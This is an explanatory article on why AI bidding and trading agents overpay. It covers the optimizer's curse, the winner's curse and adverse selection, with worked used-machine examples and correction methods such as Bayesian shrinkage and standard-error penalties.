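# The optimizer's curse and adverse selection in AI agents that trade or bid

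## Three ways a bidding agent comes to overpay

A bidding or trading agent is a program that chooses bids, prices or trades on someone's behalf. It may be a large language model, a policy learned from data or a fixed rule. Each kind estimates what every option is worth, picks the one that looks best and acts on it. The agent's value estimate for an option equals the true value plus an error.

An agent's estimation errors mostly do not even out in markets, because the deals it ends up with are not a random sample of the deals it looked at. An agent that takes the option with the highest estimate tends to choose one it has overrated, which is the optimizer's curse. In an auction, the agent wins mostly when its rivals' estimates were lower than its own, and if it ignores this when bidding, it suffers the winner's curse. A seller who knows what the goods are worth will sell only when the price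 is good for the seller, which is adverse selection. Each problem can occur without the other two, and each needs its own remedy.

### Where such agents work

Automated auctions set prices for much of the web's commerce, including advertising. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) describes how many ad platforms give bidders an estimated chance of winning at each possible bid, then let the advertiser or its agent choose the bid. Purchasing agents face a similar task. The paper also tests small language models on choosing a bid for a listing, using data from eBay.

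In finance, the New York investing app Public announced in September 2026 that its users can use AI agents to trade contracts on real-world events. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, reported that the agents can also use prediction-market prices as a signal for the rest of a portfolio. Resale agents buy goods to sell later, so their value estimates are forecasts of a later price. The example below involves used machines bought for resale.

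### Auctions, quotes and values

In a sealed-bid auction, bidders submit their bids without seeing the others. The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid under first-price rules, which have spread in display advertising, or the second-highest bid under second-price rules. In procurement auctions, suppliers bid and the lowest bid wins, so the danger is that a supplier underestimates its own costs.

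A private value differs from bidder to bidder, and each bidder knows its own. *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of that year's economics prize, gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where how much you would enjoy the evening doesn't depend on how keen other people are. A common value is the same for every bidder, but each can only estimate it. The paper's example is a raw diamond, whose value to any dealer is the price the cut stones will fetch. Most goods have both private and common value. An energy company bidding for a gas field cares about the size of the reservoir, which is common to all bidders, and about its own extraction costs, which are private. Rivals' bids give a bidder information about the common part of a good's value.

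Traders in securities and event contracts often post quotes instead of bidding in an auction. A bid quote is a price at which the trader will buy, and an ask quote is a price at which it will sell. The gap between them helps cover the trader's losses to people who know more. A quote is a standing offer, so the other side chooses when to take it.

Estimates can be wrong because of noise, which is error that scatters in both directions and averages to zero, or bias, which is error that tends to go in one direction. The prior is what the agent believes about a value before it sees the estimate, and the posterior is what it should believe afterwards.

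### A hundred used machines

An agent screens 100 used machines, each priced at $10,000, by inspecting each one and estimating its resale value. The true resale values average $10,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000, so about two thirds of the machines are worth between $9,000 and $11,000. The agent's errors are pure noise, independent from machine to machine, and also have a standard deviation of $1,000.

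The agent's prior is the distribution of resale values. If the agent estimates a machine at $12,000, its posterior should centre on about $11,000, because a high estimate is evidence of both a good machine and an upward error. An agent that takes its estimates at face value doesn't make this correction.

### The agent's own choice: the optimizer's curse

In the first case, a liquidator owns all the machines, has inspected none of them, and will sell any of them at the tag price to the first buyer who asks. No other buyer has turned up. The agent buys the machine with the highest estimate and expects to resell it for that amount.

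The agent should expect the machine it ranks highest to disappoint. Among 100 machines, it almost always badly overrates a few, and these end up at the top of its ranking alongside the machines that really are good. On average, the top estimate is about $13,500, while that machine's resale value is about $11,800.

An agent can, on average, overestimate the value of the machine it chooses even if its estimates are unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let A be the machine the agent chooses and B the machine with the highest true value. The agent chose A, so A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's. The error on A, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the error on B. Since the estimates don't affect which machine is B, the error on B averages zero if the estimates are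 unbiased, so the error on A averages zero or more.

The purchase was good because the agent paid $10,000 for a machine worth $11,800 and, since all its estimates were equally noisy, no other machine was a better bet. Gelman (2026) makes the same general point in *The optimizer's curse*, that the fault lies in the forecast and not in the choice. The agent loses money when it acts on the forecast. For example, if it spends $2,500 on transport and storage because an estimate of $13,500 appears to leave $1,000 to spare, it loses about $700 on average.

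Harrison and March (1984) used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between a decision's actual value and its estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduced the current term and showed that the average surprise is negative for anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate and believes that estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Gelman and two colleagues (2007) independently reached much the same result for decision trees, but their paper has rarely been cited.

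The effect can occur without rivals or sellers, when a program chooses among its own noisy scores. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions, scored the rewrites on a small set of test items and kept the best scorer whenever it beat the current version. The final score on those items exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. As the paper's title shows, some authors also call this a winner's curse, so readers of this literature have to check what did the selecting in each study.

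### Rivals' lower bids: the winner's curse

In the next case, the liquidator has only one machine to sell, so the agent can't choose among several. The liquidator still knows nothing about it and sells it in a sealed-bid first-price auction. The machine's resale value is the same for every bidder. The agent and four rival dealers each estimate that value, with independent errors of the same size as before, and each of the five bids $500 below its own estimate.

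The dealer with the highest estimate wins. The highest of five such estimates exceeds the true value by about $1,160 on average, so the winner loses about $660. The agent's errors still average zero over all the auctions it enters, but it usually loses the auctions where its estimate is low, so those low errors do little to offset the high ones it pays for.

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the winner's curse in 1971 to explain why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so poorly. According to the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, the phrase first appeared in their article. They argued that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued, even if its estimates are right on average. Winning against more rivals is a stronger sign of having overvalued the tract. A bidder might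 feel fine about beating two or three others, they wrote, but "how should he feel if he won against 50 others?" *On Competitive Bidding* later supported their hypothesis with a mathematical model and extended it well beyond their case.

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes two versions of the curse. In the first, the winner pays more than the item is worth and loses money. In the second, the winner still makes a profit, but a smaller one than it expected. Neither would happen if all bidders were fully rational, because each would work out beforehand what winning would reveal and bid lower. The curse arises when bidders make too small a reduction or none at all. The right reduction depends on the number of rivals and how noisy the value estimates are, and a $500 reduction was plainly too small here.

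The problem disappears when values are purely private. If the agent's owner wants the machine for a factory and knows what it will earn there, lower bids from four dealers are no reason to revise that figure.

### The seller's knowledge: adverse selection

In this case the agent has no rivals either, and it faces a different seller, an owner who has run the machine for years and knows exactly what it would sell for. The agent doesn't inspect the machine. It knows only that machines of this sort sell for $10,000 on average, so it offers $10,000. The owner accepts if the machine is worth less than that and otherwise keeps it.

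About half of such owners accept, and their machines are worth about $9,200 on average. The agent loses about $800 per purchase, even though its estimate is right for machines in general. Lowering the offer doesn't prevent the loss, because at any price the agent gets only the machines worth less than its offer. At $9,000, about one owner in six accepts, and those machines are worth roughly $8,500 on average.

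*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes this mechanism in the used car market. In its worked example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners know the quality of their own car, and buyers value any car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The cars on the market therefore average p/2 in quality, which makes them worth three quarters of p to a buyer. As a result, nobody buys at any price, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

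Whether the market collapses depends on how much quality varies relative to the gains from trade. The machines vary far less in quality than Akerlof's cars. A buyer that valued each machine 50% more than its seller did would profit at a price of $10,000, because the machines it received would be worth an average of about $13,800 to it. Adverse selection would still make the buyer's profit smaller than a naive forecast, but the market would not collapse.

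Akerlof took the phrase "adverse selection" from insurance textbooks, which used it to describe how, when premiums rise, the people who buy or keep a policy tend to be those who expect to claim. The same arithmetic applies to a problem that Samuelson and Bazerman set in 1985, in which a buyer bids for a company whose value only its owners know. Thaler presents it as an extreme form of the winner's curse, but there are no rival bidders. The buyer loses money because the owners can refuse a bid, which makes the problem a case of adverse selection.

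Adverse selection is a current problem in prediction markets. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, described insider trading on such markets as rampant. An agent that quotes a price on whether a military operation will take place by Friday may be trading with someone who has seen the orders.

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, trace the winner's curse and losses from adverse selection to one mistake. A player may correctly predict how often others will bid low or accept an offer, yet underestimate how closely those actions depend on what the others know. The two problems can also occur together. According to the Academy's account of economist Robert Wilson's work, the winner's curse is worse when some rivals are better informed, and bidders at a disadvantage then bid even lower or stay away. In the optimizer's curse, the agent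 ignores its own ranking of the options rather than misreading other people.

A single purchase can involve all three errors. An agent might rank 100 machines, then bid against four dealers for the top one, whose owner can refuse the bid. Correcting only for the ranking leaves the other two errors in place, because the prior used in that correction describes machines in general rather than those on which four dealers bid less or those whose owners accepted the agent's bid.

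### Bias, bad luck and plain slips

A biased estimator is wrong even before any selection happens. Suppose the agent's model was trained on a year of unusually high prices and values every machine $500 too high. All 100 estimates contain that error, including those for machines the agent never bought. With the three selection errors, the average error over everything the agent valued is zero, and the overestimate appears only among the deals it got.

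Bad luck is the ordinary scatter of outcomes around their average. For example, resale prices may dip in the week of the sale, or a machine may break in transit. Luck evens out over many purchases, but the effect of selection doesn't, so making a thousand purchases under the conditions described above only makes an overall loss more certain.

Some overpayment has none of these three causes. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, small reasoning models passed over the best bid even when the values they had written down ranked it first, so better value estimates would not fix this error. Their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu. With a fixed allowance of reasoning on the eBay data, wrong answers cost 7 to 17 percent of the surplus that a simple calculator would have earned.

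| Cause | What selects the deals | Average error over everything valued | Average error over purchases | What removes it in the machine example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's curse | The agent's own ranking | Zero | Too high | Buying a machine at random |
| Winner's curse | Rivals' lower bids | Zero | Too high | Having no rivals |
| Adverse selection | The seller's knowledge | Zero | Too high | A seller who knows no more than the agent |
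| Biased estimator | Nothing | Too high | Too high | Subtracting the average error |
| Bad luck | Nothing | Near zero | Near zero in the long run | More purchases |

An auditor who has only the purchase records sees only the fourth column, where the first four causes look the same. The third column would distinguish the biased estimator, but it requires the resale values of machines the agent did not buy, which the agent's own records rarely include.

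## How large the overestimate is

An agent's owner can calculate the average size of the optimizer's curse before the agent buys anything. It depends on how many options the agent compares, how far apart their true values are, how noisy the estimates are, and whether the errors on different options are correlated.

### The proof

In symbols, the earlier argument about the agent's pick, A, and the truly best option, B, is:

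estimate(A) − value(A) ≥ estimate(B) − value(A) ≥ estimate(B) − value(B)

If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the average overestimate of the pick is at least zero. For this to hold, the errors need not be normal, independent or equally large.

The average overestimate is zero only if the agent is certain to pick the best option, and is otherwise positive (*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, 2019). Even with noisy estimates, the agent is certain to pick the best option if the options are so far apart that the noise never changes their order, or if every estimate contains the same error.

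The result also covers an agent that sets quantities instead of picking from a list. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive it from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. In one example, they chose a portfolio of 40 assets to minimise a risk criterion on 100 observations of returns, and scoring the portfolio on the same observations made it look better than it was.

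### Options of equal value

The overestimate is easiest to calculate when all N options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normal with the same standard deviation. The agent then picks the option with the largest error. The average overestimate is the errors' standard deviation multiplied by the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Number of options | Overestimate, in standard deviations of the error |
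|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The figure for five also gives the $1,160 overestimate in the five-dealer auction, because the machine was worth the same to every dealer.

These multipliers come from numerical integration. *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (Grossmann, 2022) shows that the largest of N draws has density N·f(x)·F(x)^(N−1), where f is the density of a single draw and F(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. Averaging x over that density gives 3.2414 for 1,000 draws. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the exact values up to N = 200. The multiplier grows slowly, rising by only 0.24 between 100 options and 200. The same source gives an upper bound, √(2 ln N), which shows this slow growth but is too high to use as an estimate. For 100 options the bound is 3.03, while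 the true multiplier is 2.51.

For a given amount of noise, the overestimate is largest when all the options have the same true value. The error on the chosen option cannot exceed the largest error among all the options, and it equals that error when the true values are equal. An auditor who knows only the amount of noise and the number of options can therefore use the table as an upper bound, provided the errors are roughly normal and independent.

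### Options that differ

The resale values of the 100 used machines have a standard deviation of $1,000, and so do the errors in estimating them. Variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of about $1,414. The highest of the 100 estimates is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above the $10,000 average, at $13,546. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average half of the extra $3,546 is real. The machine is therefore worth $11,773 on average, which is $1,773 less than its estimate.

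More generally, let τ be the standard deviation of the true values, σ that of the errors, and m the multiplier from the table. If both are normal:

- the pick's true value exceeds the average by m·τ²/√(τ² + σ²)
- the pick's estimate exceeds its true value by m·σ²/√(τ² + σ²)

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) gives the first formula for the overestimate in a system that generates N candidate actions and takes the one its verifier scores highest. The paper also checks the formula by simulation.

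Reducing the noise therefore both shrinks the overestimate and leads to a better choice of machine. If a better inspection halves the error to $500, the overestimate falls to $561 and the chosen machine is worth $12,243. If the error doubles to $2,000, the overestimate grows to $4,486 and the chosen machine is worth only $11,121. When some estimates are noisier than others, the noisier ones are overrepresented at the top of the ranking, so the noise distorts which machine is chosen as well as the estimate of its value.

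However, a low average error over all options does not guarantee a small overestimate for the chosen one. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an estimator whose mean squared error shrinks to zero as data accumulate, while its overestimate for the chosen decision stays above a fixed positive amount. The estimator is also stable, so re-estimating on a split or resampled dataset would reproduce the overestimate.

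### Smith and Winkler's corrected figures

Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated how the spacing between options' true values affects the overestimate. They used three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The figures in that paper were wrong. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces the mistake to an error in the simulation model and provides new figures.

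| Gap Δ between true values | Overestimate, 2006 figure | Overestimate, 2007 correction | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |

Wider spacing still reduces the overestimate, but much more slowly than the paper suggested. At a gap of 2.0, the agent picks the best option 92 percent of the time, and its estimate is still too high by a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Ben-Haim's 2019 lecture notes still reproduce the old figures.

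The 2006 figures closely match the amount by which the top estimate exceeds the value of the *best* option, not the value of the option the agent picked. At a gap of 1.0, the highest of the three estimates averages 1.22 and the best option is worth 1.0, a difference of 0.22. But the agent sometimes picks one of the other two options, so its pick is worth 0.32 less than the best option on average. The average overestimate of the pick is therefore 0.22 + 0.32 = 0.54.

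*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes three quantities that are all called the "winner's curse": the error measured against the selected option, the error measured against the best option, and regret, which is the value lost by not picking the best. The first is the sum of the other two. Among the 100 machines, the best one is worth $12,508 on average. The top estimate is $1,038 higher than that and the machine picked is worth $735 less, so the estimate exceeds the picked machine's value by $1,773.

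### Errors that options share

An agent that values every machine with the same price model will make some of the same errors on all of them. Smith and Winkler illustrated the effect with two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say $1,000. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the higher estimate is $500 too high on average. If the errors are identical, the average overestimate is zero. If they are opposite, one estimate is always too high, so the average overestimate is $1,000.

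An error common to all options raises or lowers every estimate equally, so only errors that differ between options affect the ranking. If half of the error variance in the machine example is common to all 100 machines, the overestimate caused by selection falls from $1,773 to about $1,024, and the chosen machine is worth about $12,047 instead of $11,773.

The common part of the error still affects the forecast. It can raise or lower the estimates in any one batch, and screening more machines in that batch doesn't average it out. If the agent keeps using the same price model, the error becomes a lasting bias, which adds to the overestimate from selection. With an upward bias of $500, the original overestimate of $1,773 becomes $2,273.

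Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much shared evidence reduces the overestimate. They had 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, and used them to pick the most accurate of eight configurations of a small language model. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded its true accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. When each configuration had eight questions of its own, the excess was about 21.4 points. Part of that difference arises because eight questions are a noisier test than 64, but a tester with a fixed number of questions faces this same choice between sharing and dividing them. Sharing the questions gave a smaller overestimate in all 220 comparisons that were precise enough to tell which method did better. A purchasing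 agent can do something similar by valuing all its options against the same reference prices and demand scenarios.

### Rare large errors

The figures so far assume normally distributed errors. For independent errors of any shape, Viakhirev and colleagues proved that the average overestimate cannot exceed √((N−1)/(2N)) times the square root of the summed error variances. For equally noisy options, this limit is 1.41 standard deviations with five options and 7.04 with 100, compared with 1.16 and 2.51 for normal errors. The shape of the errors therefore matters much more to an agent that compares many options.

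When scores cannot exceed 100 percent, there is little room to overestimate candidates whose true accuracy is already close to that limit. In three of the nine candidate pools in the same study, all eight candidates had accuracies above 95 percent. With eight questions each, a normal model predicted optimism of 7.6 to 7.9 points for these pools, but the true figure was 2.1 to 2.4.

The overestimate is worse when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than a normal distribution implies. Suppose an agent sees one estimate far above all the others. If errors are normal, an enormous error is so unlikely that the option is probably good as well as overrated. But if errors are heavy-tailed, the estimate is more likely to come from a single huge error, and the agent can learn almost nothing from it about the option's value.

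In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied an agent that accepts only options with estimates above a threshold. They proved that if the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, their average true value rises without limit.

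*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) studies the case where true values have an upper limit and the agent picks the highest-scoring of N candidates. As N grows, the pick's true value approaches the maximum if the errors are normal. It levels off below the maximum if they follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink more slowly, and eventually returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, the pick's true value peaked and then declined under each of the four heaviest-tailed error distributions tested.

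Normal errors can also do this if the worst options are the hardest to value. Both Gui and colleagues and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derive cases in which bad candidates have noisier scores and so dominate the top of the ranking. The pick can then be worse than a random choice.

It is less clear how often real estimates behave this way. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two language reward models, which rate the quality of text, looked mostly light-tailed. Gui and colleagues found few declines in public data on such models, and all of them were in code generation. Neither group tested price estimates, where a misread currency or a confused model number could produce an error many times the usual size.

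### What more searching buys

An agent can now easily screen thousands of listings or generate hundreds of candidate actions. With normally distributed errors, searching more options leads to a better pick on average, but the agent also overestimates its value by more. The last column below adds a rare large error to the machine example. In one inspection in 100, the agent confuses two machine models, which raises or lowers its estimate by a further $10,000 with equal probability, so the estimates are still unbiased.

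| Machines screened | Top estimate | Its true value | Overestimate | True value of the pick with rare mix-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $12,176 | $11,088 | $1,088 | about $11,000 |
| 100 | $13,546 | $11,773 | $1,773 | about $11,100 |
| 1,000 | $14,584 | $12,292 | $2,292 | about $10,800 |

Without mix-ups, going from 100 machines to 1,000 raises the true value of the chosen machine by $519 but raises the top estimate by $1,038. An agent that takes its estimates at face value will therefore pay up to twice what the extra search is worth. At $1 per inspection, screening the additional 900 machines costs $900, so the agent loses $381 on a search that looks like a $138 gain by its estimates.

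When the agent can mix up machines, searching 1,000 instead of 100 makes the purchase itself worse. Among 100 machines, the chance that the agent mistakes at least one for a better machine is about 39 percent, and such a machine almost always gets the highest estimate. Among 1,000 machines, the chance is over 99 percent, so the agent nearly always buys a machine it has confused with a better one, and overestimates it by more than $10,000 on average.

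A trial on small batches may not reveal a fault in an agent's highest scores. Gui and colleagues show that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on the pick until the agent compares about 1/δ candidates. An agent that chose well from batches of 100 could therefore have a fault in the top 0.01% of its scores that would start to determine its purchases when it screened 10,000 listings at a time.

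## Correcting the estimates before choosing

An agent that knows roughly how much true values vary and how noisy its estimates are can correct each estimate before ranking the options. In 2006, Smith and Winkler proposed doing this by shrinkage, which moves every estimate towards the average of similar cases and moves noisier estimates further.

### The shrinkage formula

Let τ and σ again be the standard deviations of the true values and the errors, both normal, and let m now stand for the prior mean. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of a true value v, given an estimate x, is proportional to

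exp(−(v − m)²/2τ² − (x − v)²/2σ²)

This is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where (v − m)/τ² = (x − v)/σ². Solving for v gives

posterior mean = m + w(x − m), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the share of the estimates' variance that comes from real differences in value. For the 100 used machines, w is one half, so the top estimate of $13,546 shrinks to $11,773, which is what the machine with the top estimate is worth on average.

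The two figures agree because the posterior mean already takes into account the estimates that determine the agent's pick. The raw estimate is unbiased for a given machine because its errors would average out if the agent inspected that machine many times. But the agent knows only the estimates, not the machine's true value, and the posterior mean is the average true value of machines with estimates like these. Once the agent has all 100 estimates, learning that a machine came top adds no information. The pick's average true value therefore equals its posterior mean, and the expected disappointment is zero. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) credits Dawid (1994) with first arguing that a posterior needs no further adjustment for selection.

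Estimates corrected with Smith and Winkler's remedy still contain errors, but if the prior is right, those errors average zero for every possible set of original estimates, even for the option that ranks highest. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, lukeprog's blog post presenting the remedy, objected that the corrected figures are just new estimates with the same problem. This objection has some merit if the prior is wrong.

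### A choice that shrinkage reverses

When all estimates are equally noisy and the errors are normal, shrinkage changes the forecast but not the ranking. When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change the ranking.

Suppose the agent values one machine at $13,000 from a few photographs, with an error of $2,000, and another at $12,000 after a full inspection, with an error of $500. For the first machine, w is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the estimate shrinks to $10,600. For the second, w is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the estimate shrinks to $11,600. If each costs $10,000, the agent should buy the second machine, because its expected profit is $1,600, compared with $600 for the first. There is still a 16 percent chance that the first machine is worth more.

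The agent can check how wrong its inputs would have to be to reverse this choice again. With the other inputs held fixed, the first machine comes out ahead only if the average machine is worth more than about $11,670, the standard deviation of true values is above about $2,690, or the error on the photographs is below about $935. An owner who finds all three implausible can trust the choice without knowing any input precisely.

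### Where the prior comes from

An agent that compares many similar options can estimate the prior from the options themselves, a method called empirical Bayes. The average of the estimates serves as the prior mean m, and the variance of the estimates minus the error variance gives an estimate of the prior variance τ². *Valuing Winners* uses this method, and when the options differ in noise, it subtracts the average squared standard error instead of a single error variance.

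An example in the comments on the same post illustrates the method with ten numbered boxes of gold coins. One is marked 50, which is its exact count. Each of the other nine is marked with its count plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those nine numbers are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. They average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5, while the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. That leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so w is 0.07 and the estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to 49.4. The agent should therefore take the box marked 50. The other nine boxes each held 45 coins.

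The corrected figure of 49.4 was still 4.4 coins too high, mostly because the agent used the average of the nine estimates as its prior mean, and their errors happened to average 3.6. Small batches also make τ² hard to estimate. With 100 machines and a correct weight of 0.5, the estimated weight w falls between about 0.42 and 0.56 in two batches out of three. With five machines, about a quarter of batches have estimates that vary less than expected from the errors alone. The method then sets w to zero and gives all five machines the same value. An agent that sees only a few options at a time should pool them with earlier batches.

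The agent can also estimate w from past deals by fitting a line to resale value against original estimate. If it chose its purchases by their estimates alone, the line's slope estimates w even though the records leave out every machine it rejected. The slope doesn't carry over to deals that rivals or informed sellers helped to select, which is why shrinkage alone doesn't correct the winner's curse.

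The prior mean should ideally come from outside the agent's own estimates. If its price estimates are all $500 too high, their average is too, and shrinking towards that average removes none of the bias. Shrinking them halfway towards the average of actual sale prices would remove half of it.

### Options that are not alike

Shrinkage assumes that the options come from one population. Suppose a few of the 100 machines are a newer model that averages $13,000. With a $10,000 prior mean and w at one half, an accurate estimate of $13,000 for one of them shrinks to $11,500, so the agent may pass up a good purchase. *Valuing Winners* lists this as a limitation of empirical Bayes, which can undervalue an option that really is far better than the rest.

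Some models of machine will have too few sales to support a separate prior. A hierarchical model is a compromise that estimates an average for each group and pulls it towards the overall average, more strongly for groups with little data. Gelman's 2007 paper on decision trees used this approach, as did Smith and Winkler.

Meta runs many online experiments and uses the same data to pick the best treatment and measure its effect. An earlier paper also titled *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor, so that the results depend less on the choice of prior. The calculation needs no numerical integration, which matters for an agent that must value thousands of listings quickly.

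### Wrong priors and guessed error sizes

The weight w depends only on the ratio of τ to σ, so overstating the spread of true values has the same effect as understating the noise. If the agent's estimate of the spread is twice the actual value, it uses a weight of 0.8 and values the top machine at $12,837, which is $1,064 too high. An estimate of half the actual spread gives a weight of 0.2 and a valuation $1,064 too low. Both errors are smaller than the $1,773 overestimate without shrinkage. However, if the estimates are accurate and the correct weight is close to 1, heavy shrinkage is worse than none.

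Too much shrinkage is also harder to detect than too little. An agent that shrinks its estimates too little overpays, and the loss eventually appears in its books, but one that shrinks them too much turns down good machines and has no record of what it missed.

Error sizes are often guesses as well. Inspecting the same machine twice gives some evidence, because the difference between two independent estimates has twice the error variance of one. But if both inspections rely on the same price model, that model's errors cancel in the difference, and the agent looks more accurate than it is. The same problem arises when a language model values a listing twice from the same description.

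Heavy-tailed errors need a different formula, because shrinkage under a normal model takes the same fraction off every estimate, however extreme. With some error distributions, a higher estimate can even indicate a lower value. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the true value is −1 or +1 and the error is −10 or +10. An estimate of 9 then implies a value of −1, while the lower estimate of −9 implies +1.

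The rare mix-ups in the machine example, which raise or lower an estimate by $10,000, have a similar effect. The table compares the normal formula with the correct posterior mean, which allows for mix-ups.

| Estimate | Normal shrinkage | Allowing for mix-ups |
|---|---|---|
| $13,000 | $11,500 | $11,500 |
| $15,000 | $12,500 | about $12,475 |
| $16,000 | $13,000 | about $10,860 |
| $20,000 | $15,000 | about $10,000 |

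An estimate of $16,000 implies a lower expected value than one of $13,000, because there is a 43 percent chance that it comes from a mix-up. At $20,000 a mix-up is almost certain, so the estimate is no evidence that the machine is valuable. An agent that ranks machines by the last column avoids nearly all the bad purchases that made searching 1,000 machines worse than searching 100. If the true values have heavy tails and the errors are normal, extreme estimates should instead be shrunk less than they are under the normal formula.

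### Subtracting a multiple of the standard error

A simpler rule needs no prior. The agent subtracts c standard errors from each estimate and picks the option with the highest result. With the two machines above, the agent picks the fully inspected one if c is greater than two thirds.

*Comparing predicted prices in auctions for online advertising* (Bax, Kuratti and colleagues, 2011) studies this rule on Yahoo's Right Media Exchange, which auctioned advertising space. Some advertisers paid each time their ad appeared, others only if a user clicked, and others only if the user took an action such as buying something. To compare these bids, the exchange multiplied each one by an estimated response rate and showed the ad with the highest expected revenue.

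Rare responses are harder to estimate. After 10,000 showings, the typical error is about 8 percent for an ad that gets a click once in 100 showings, and about 25 percent for one that gets a purchase once in 1,000. Ads priced per showing have no such error. Bax and colleagues reported that, without corrections, estimated revenue would have differed from actual revenue by about 20 percent for winning pay-per-action ads and by less than 10 percent for winning pay-per-click ads. McAfee (2011), in *The Design of Advertising Exchanges*, called this the "machine learner's curse" and noted that it arises even when every advertiser bids its true value, because the exchange itself makes the errors.

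Bax and colleagues proved that a small penalty, with c slightly above zero, increases the average true value of the pick under certain conditions. There must be at least three options, with true values that are independent draws from the same distribution. The estimates must be unbiased, with normal errors whose standard deviations are known and not all equal.

The proof looks at near ties for the top estimate, because a tiny penalty changes the choice only there. In the paper's example, three ads are each worth 7 or 10 with equal probability, and the errors in their estimates have standard deviations of 0, 1 and 2. When the first two ads are nearly tied but have different true values, the tie must be at 7 or 10, because the first ad's estimate is exact. The second ad's error must be about 3 in size either way, so the two cases are equally likely before considering the third ad. For the tie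 to be at the top, the third ad's estimate must be lower, which is more likely when the tie is at 10. The exact ad is therefore more often the one worth 10, so breaking the tie in its favour raises the expected value of the chosen ad.

The shrinkage formula leads to the same result because it pulls noisier estimates further toward the average. If two estimates are equal, the noisier one ends up lower when both are above the average and higher when both are below it. The top estimate among many options is usually above average, so a penalty on noise usually adjusts it in the right direction. With only two options, the two cases cancel out, and a very small penalty has no effect on average.

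The theorem doesn't determine how large c should be. In simulated auctions with 4 to 40 ads, revenue rose with c up to a point and then fell, and the best c was higher when there were more ads. Even with the best c, the largest auctions earned about 5 percent less than they would have with perfect knowledge and picked the best ad only about half the time.

Bax and colleagues also simulated search pages with five advertising slots, using a separate c for each slot.

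| Ads competing | Best c for the top slot | Revenue lost without a penalty | Revenue lost with the best penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.41 | 3.77% | 3.22% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 3.91% | 3.72% |
| 20 | 1.23 | 5.28% | 4.54% |
| 30 | 1.46 | 6.21% | 4.91% |

The gains are modest but worthwhile for an exchange that runs billions of auctions. With six ads, the best c for the lowest three slots was negative, which gives noisier ads a bonus. The bonus helps because the ads left for those slots are more likely to have estimates that are too low.

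If c is too high, the agent gives up too much expected value to avoid uncertainty. At c = 3, it would rank a machine estimated at $11,000 with an error of $100 above one estimated at $12,000 with an error of $500, although their posterior means are about $10,990 and $11,600. The penalised figure also isn't a forecast, so an agent that uses the rule to choose still needs another estimate of what its choice is worth. An agent that always avoids unfamiliar machines never finds out what they sell for, and both McAfee and Bax et al. point out that learning about uncertain options has value.

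### Ignoring the noisiest options

The theorem compares a small penalty with no penalty, but it doesn't show how far either falls short of the best possible choice. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proved that both can fall short by an arbitrarily large factor, even if c can depend on the estimates and their noise levels.

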